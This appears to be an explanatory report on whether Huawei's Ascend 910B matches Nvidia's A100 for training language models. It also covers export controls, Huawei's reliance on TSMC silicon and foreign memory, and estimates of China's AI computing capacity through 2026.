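No independent team appears to have published a test that trains the same language model on 910Bs and A100s under equal conditions. Some direct comparisons exist for other kinds of work. *Deep Recommender Models Inference* (2025) estimates that the Ascend 910 should be 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as the A100 on most of the recommendation-system inference tasks it covers. But that estimate is based on the chips' declared specifications, and real memory access would be slower, according to the paper.

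The nearest thing to an outside training test comes from He and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company ModelBest. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on two Nvidia H100s and on two chips they called only "Ascend 910". With the standard software for each, MFU was 48.5% on the H100s and 40.2% on the Ascends. The researchers then had an AI agent write a new training program for each type of chip, which raised MFU to 50.8% on the H100s and 46.4% on the Ascends. The much bigger gain on the Ascends suggests that their standard software had been wasting more of their speed.

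These results allow a rough comparison of the 910B with the A100. If an A100 ran the model at the same MFU as an H100, and the Ascend figure applied to every 910B, a 910B3 with standard software would train at about 83% of the A100's speed and a 910B1 at about 106%. Much of Wang's range could therefore come from differences between chips that share the name 910B. An A100 might well reach a higher MFU than an H100, whose memory has to supply data for more arithmetic, so the real percentages are probably somewhat lower.

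The test also used 2026 software, which iFlytek did not have in 2023, and it ran on two chips, which put little load on a network. When the same team ran the 1-billion-parameter model on 32 Ascend chips with Huawei's standard software, MFU was only 33.6%.

The evidence on model quality is better for Huawei. Chen and colleagues trained models on the same data with their own Ascend software and with a program from Nvidia's ecosystem, and the scores on general tests differed by at most 1.5 points. Using Ascend chips took extra time and engineering effort, but it did not seem to produce a worse model.

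### The Spark models since 2024

iFlytek has kept training on Chinese chips. In April 2025 it upgraded Spark X1, which has 70 billion parameters, and claimed that it now matched OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 in overall performance, according to The Star's *No need for Nvidia*. By then the first phase of a second cluster, Feixing Two, was in operation.

Spark X1.5 followed in November 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 293 billion parameters, of which it uses 30 billion at a time. iFlytek said it reached more than 95% of the overall performance of GPT-5 at the "high" setting, which was OpenAI's leading model that year. The company also called Spark the only mainstream Chinese model trained entirely on domestic chips, but it counted as mainstream only the ten models with the most app downloads or the largest shares of public tenders. That definition evidently excluded Huawei's own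 Pangu models.

These models are good evidence that Chinese chips can support serious development over several years. They are weaker evidence about the 910B, because iFlytek has not always said which chips it used, and a company can make up for a slow chip with more chips or more time.

iFlytek has also had to work on efficiency again for each new kind of training. With X1, it was reinforcement learning on long answers, and with X1.5 it was the mixture-of-experts design. When the company released Spark-X2.6 in October 2026, Liu said that it had broken through "the efficiency bottleneck of long-horizon task training on domestic chips", according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026). Long-horizon tasks are jobs that a model carries out over many steps. Liu gave no percentage this time and did not mention the A100.

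## Equal in supply: what the claim showed about China's computing power

Even if a 910B had trained models as fast as an A100, China would still have needed enough of them, good ways to link them, and developers willing to use them. A fast chip is of little use without a factory to make it, as the Biren BR100 shows. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, this Chinese chip was allegedly the fastest on the market when it came out in 2022. Export restrictions then cut Biren off from TSMC, and the company never made the chip in large quantities.

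### Two readings of the same chip

People have drawn opposite conclusions about American export controls from the 910B. One is that the controls had failed. The 2022 rule set its limit just below the A100, and less than a year later Huawei, which was under even tighter sanctions, had a chip at about the A100's level. Epoch AI puts the 910B's price at about $16,000, compared with $44,000 for Nvidia's newer H100, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could get roughly the same peak speed from three 910Bs at a similar price.

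On this view, Huawei also gained its customers because of the controls. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before the controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to 50%. He also said that spring that China was "right behind us". Huang had a commercial reason to stress the threat, since he was lobbying President Trump to let Nvidia resume sales to China.

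The other conclusion is that the controls had worked. When Liu spoke, the A100 was three years old and Nvidia was selling the H100, whose peak speed is more than three times the A100's and 2.6 times that of the fastest 910B. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are more about AI than semiconductors, and that the total computing power available to build AI is what matters. Chips a third as fast can provide the same total only if manufacturers can make three times as many.

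The 910B is mainly a test of the controls on manufacturing: the 2020 rule that cut Huawei off from its supplier, TSMC, and the later limits on chipmaking equipment and memory. If those had failed, Huawei should have been able to make the chip in China in large numbers. The chip is a poor test of the 2022 ban on selling A100s, because Huawei had documented it by that year and must have designed most of it before the ban.

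### Who bought the 910B

Reuters reported in November 2023 that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had ordered 1,600 of Huawei's 910B chips for 200 servers in August, the month of Liu's speech. Huawei had delivered about 1,000 by October. The order was tiny for a company of Baidu's size, but it came from a longtime Nvidia customer that had its own language model to train.

In February 2024 Nvidia named Huawei as a competitor in its annual report. Huang said Huawei's manufacturing technology limited it, but "they'll still be able to build very large systems" by combining many chips. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* quoted a distributor as saying customers could order the 910B but supply was "really tight". A server with eight 910Bs cost about 1.5 million yuan (about $208,000), roughly the black-market price of an A100 server. Buyers evidently thought the two were worth about the same,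 although scarcity affected both prices.

Most leading developers still preferred Nvidia. Epoch AI found that developers had used Western hardware to train more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips to run finished models and keep Nvidia chips for training. Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their training programs to its software.

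In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 910Bs, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Those counts overstate Nvidia's lead in computing power, because many of its chips were H20s, which Nvidia had slowed to 148 TFLOPS to satisfy the 2023 rule. If all had been H20s, Nvidia would have supplied less than 2.5 times as much peak 16-bit computing power as Huawei. Adding the faster chips that smugglers brought in would widen the gap.

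### Who made it

SMIC, Huawei's main Chinese manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon and come almost exclusively from the Dutch company ASML. It has to use older machines and repeat some steps, which raises costs and the chance of error. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90% at TSMC for the same class of manufacturing process.

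Large chips suffer most from this. If defects fall at random, the share of working chips shrinks exponentially as their area grows. Suppose that 40% of chips with the 910B's area of 666 square millimetres work. On the same production line, a 400-square-millimetre chip would do considerably better:

0.40^(400 ÷ 666) ≈ 0.58, or 58%

Some of Huawei's chips used silicon made by TSMC rather than SMIC. After TechInsights found TSMC silicon in a 910B in 2024, investigators looked into Sophgo, a Chinese company for which TSMC had officially made matching chips. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter and said it had obeyed the rules. Epoch AI cites an estimate that TSMC shipped more than 2 million 910B dies (pieces of silicon) to shell companies acting for Huawei.

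That number is very large beside Huawei's total output. The 910C, which followed the 910B, puts two dies of about the 910B's size in one package. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, cite Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei had sold 600,000 910Bs and 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Those chips would need:

600,000 + (2 × 907,000) ≈ 2.4 million dies

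TSMC could therefore have made as many as four-fifths of them. The real share was probably lower, since some dies would have been faulty and Huawei may have kept others in stock. Even so, the 910B was a Chinese design that depended heavily on Taiwanese manufacturing. Nobody has shown publicly which factory made the chips that iFlytek was using in August 2023.

The memory was foreign too. A teardown of the 910C found that its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million pieces before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile was enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips and expects it to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, is only starting to mass-produce HBM.

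The estimates of Huawei's output have risen over time:

| Period | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200,000 910Bs | Epoch AI, July 2025 |
| 2025 | 400,000 910Bs and 910Cs (reported target) | Epoch AI, July 2025 |
| 2025 | 800,000 Ascends | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Total to March 2026 | 600,000 910Bs and 907,000 910Cs | Cottier and Bye, November 2026 |
| 2026 | 1.5 million Ascends (forecast) | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

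The later estimate for 2025 is twice the reported target. This is partly a failure of the manufacturing controls, but Huawei reached that output using silicon and memory that the controls should have kept from it. For 2026, Epoch AI expects only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips to use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower, more ordinary memory, probably Chinese, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled parts.

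Huawei's 1.5 million chips would equal about 880,000 H100s on paper, while Nvidia's 5.9 million would equal 23 million. By this measure, Nvidia's output is about 25 times Huawei's, according to Somala and Bye (2026) in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. China's total supply is larger than Huawei's output, because other Chinese companies make AI chips and some Nvidia chips still reach the country. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites estimates from Epoch AI that China had about 15% of the world's AI computing power and the United States about 70%.

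The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that supports the controls, argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a hundredfold increase would take Huawei well past Nvidia's 2026 output. The Council argues more convincingly that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million would equal more than three years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate.

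### Making up for slower chips

In September 2025 Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, acknowledged at the company's annual conference that its individual chips were less powerful than Nvidia's. He said Huawei would make up for this by linking very large numbers of them.

The table compares the chips by their scores under the 2022 export rule (TFLOPS times bits). The 950DT is a version of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950. Its score is based on 8-bit performance, and the others are based on 16-bit performance.

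| Chip | Year | Score | Compared with an A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 1 |
| Fastest Huawei 910B | 2022 | 6,016 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,824 | 3.2 |
| Huawei 910C | 2024 | 12,032 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 40,000 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |

Huawei's newest chip, the 950, is a third weaker than the 910C on this measure. Its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because it now depends much more on SMIC, whose larger chips fail too often. The score leaves out some improvements, such as the 950's support for FP8, which the 910B lacked. Still, the drop suggests that losing TSMC was limiting the performance of Huawei's chips six years after the original ban.

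Linking more chips can make up for slower ones, up to a point. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips over a network that lets any chip reach any other at full speed. SemiAnalysis puts its peak at about 300,000 TFLOPS, almost double that of Nvidia's comparable 72-chip system. Each 910C is only a third as fast as one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but Huawei uses more than five times as many.

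Huawei planned a system of 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for late 2026. At that size, the system can no longer give every pair of chips a clear path. Nearby chips communicate quickly, but data for distant chips has to cross shared links that may be congested, so programmers must keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published the network measurements that would show how well this works.

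Better links between chips help a developer who needs one very large computer, but they do little for a country that is short of chips, because every Ascend in a SuperPoD is unavailable to anyone else.

### Running, refining and building models

*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) distinguishes two stages of training, pre-training and post-training, from inference. Pre-training, in which a model learns basic patterns from a huge body of data, takes the most computing power. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions or do particular tasks. Reports that a company "uses" Huawei chips often don't specify whether it uses them for pre-training, post-training or inference.

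Ascend chips first became established in inference. In 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that Western chips still produced most of DeepSeek's output. By December 2026 DeepSeek said Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

Training was harder. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia. In June 2026 Shen wrote that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. iFlytek had claimed since January 2024 that Spark was pre-trained on them, so Shen evidently did not count it among the top models.

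That same month, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and its partners, including Huawei, announced that they had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that DeepSeek had released. They used at least 1,000 Huawei chips, according to Feng (2026) in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*. The institute's engineers described the training in July in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026).

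They began with publicly available training settings and got an MFU of only 11.67%. Communication between chips took up 52% of the measured working time. Much of the rest went on sparse attention, in which the model selects a few relevant earlier tokens instead of using all of them. During this step, the chips spent their time collecting scattered data while their arithmetic units sat mostly idle. Ordinary matrix multiplications ran well, and the largest kept the matrix units busy more than 90% of the time.

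The engineers split the attention layers among fewer chips, which cut communication, and moved some data to the host computers' memory. They also merged small operations and built an AI agent to rewrite the slowest routines. MFU rose to 34.22%, so a job that had taken a month would take about ten days. The MFU figures from before and after this work are both for the 910C, and the earlier one shows how much speed a customer without such a team might lose.

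The training was modest compared with pre-training a large model, which takes trillions of tokens. The team prepared about 10,000 worked examples in operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport, and the model's average score on such problems rose from 70.16% to 77.33%.

China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, has done that larger job. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how its researchers pre-trained a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them used for each token, on 8,192 910Cs. Yicai's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026) reported the model's release in December as Xing4.1-Preview. The researchers designed the model around the chip, which has strong matrix units but relatively weak vector units and memory. For example, they chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones because this meant larger multiplications with less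 work in between, and training ran about 10% faster as a result.

Yicai counts 8,192 NPUs, but that may mean only half as many chips. The Shenzhen engineers treat each half of a 910C, with its own 64 GB of memory, as a separate NPU. If China Telecom counts the same way, it used 4,096 complete 910Cs, equal on paper to about 3,100 H100s. If it counts each 910C as one NPU, the total is equal on paper to about 6,200 H100s.

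정 (2026), in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*, relays claims in China's state-run Global Times that ByteDance pre-trained its Seed-OSS model on Chinese chips and that the delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible. In November the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

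This is the best later evidence that the controls have backfired. Developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to improve Huawei's software, and each model they train on Huawei's chips makes the next one easier to train. Epoch AI thinks this cycle could make Huawei's chips more competitive than their specifications suggest. But in September 2026 it judged that the cycle had barely begun and that Chinese developers still chose Nvidia when they could.

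### The size of the gap in late 2026

Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on its roofs, worked out how much heat these could remove and inferred how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's estimated sales, assuming a four-month delay for installation, to judge which chips the buildings contained.

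The Horinger data centre has an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s, or about 257,000 of the A100s that Liu used for comparison. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. The Horinger estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

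Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. James (2026) seems to contradict them in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, a July report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a 1-gigawatt site with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. Horinger's working buildings use 170 megawatts. At the same efficiency, a full gigawatt would provide the computing power of about 480,000 H100s, or roughly half that of all the 910Bs and 910Cs Huawei had sold by March. Z.ai may also use other Chinese chips, but most of the site was probably not yet running.

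Chinese customers were still short of chips at the end of 2026. In September, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. In December, according to 정, Yan Junjie, founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, said a lack of computing power was the biggest constraint on developing the company's M4 model.
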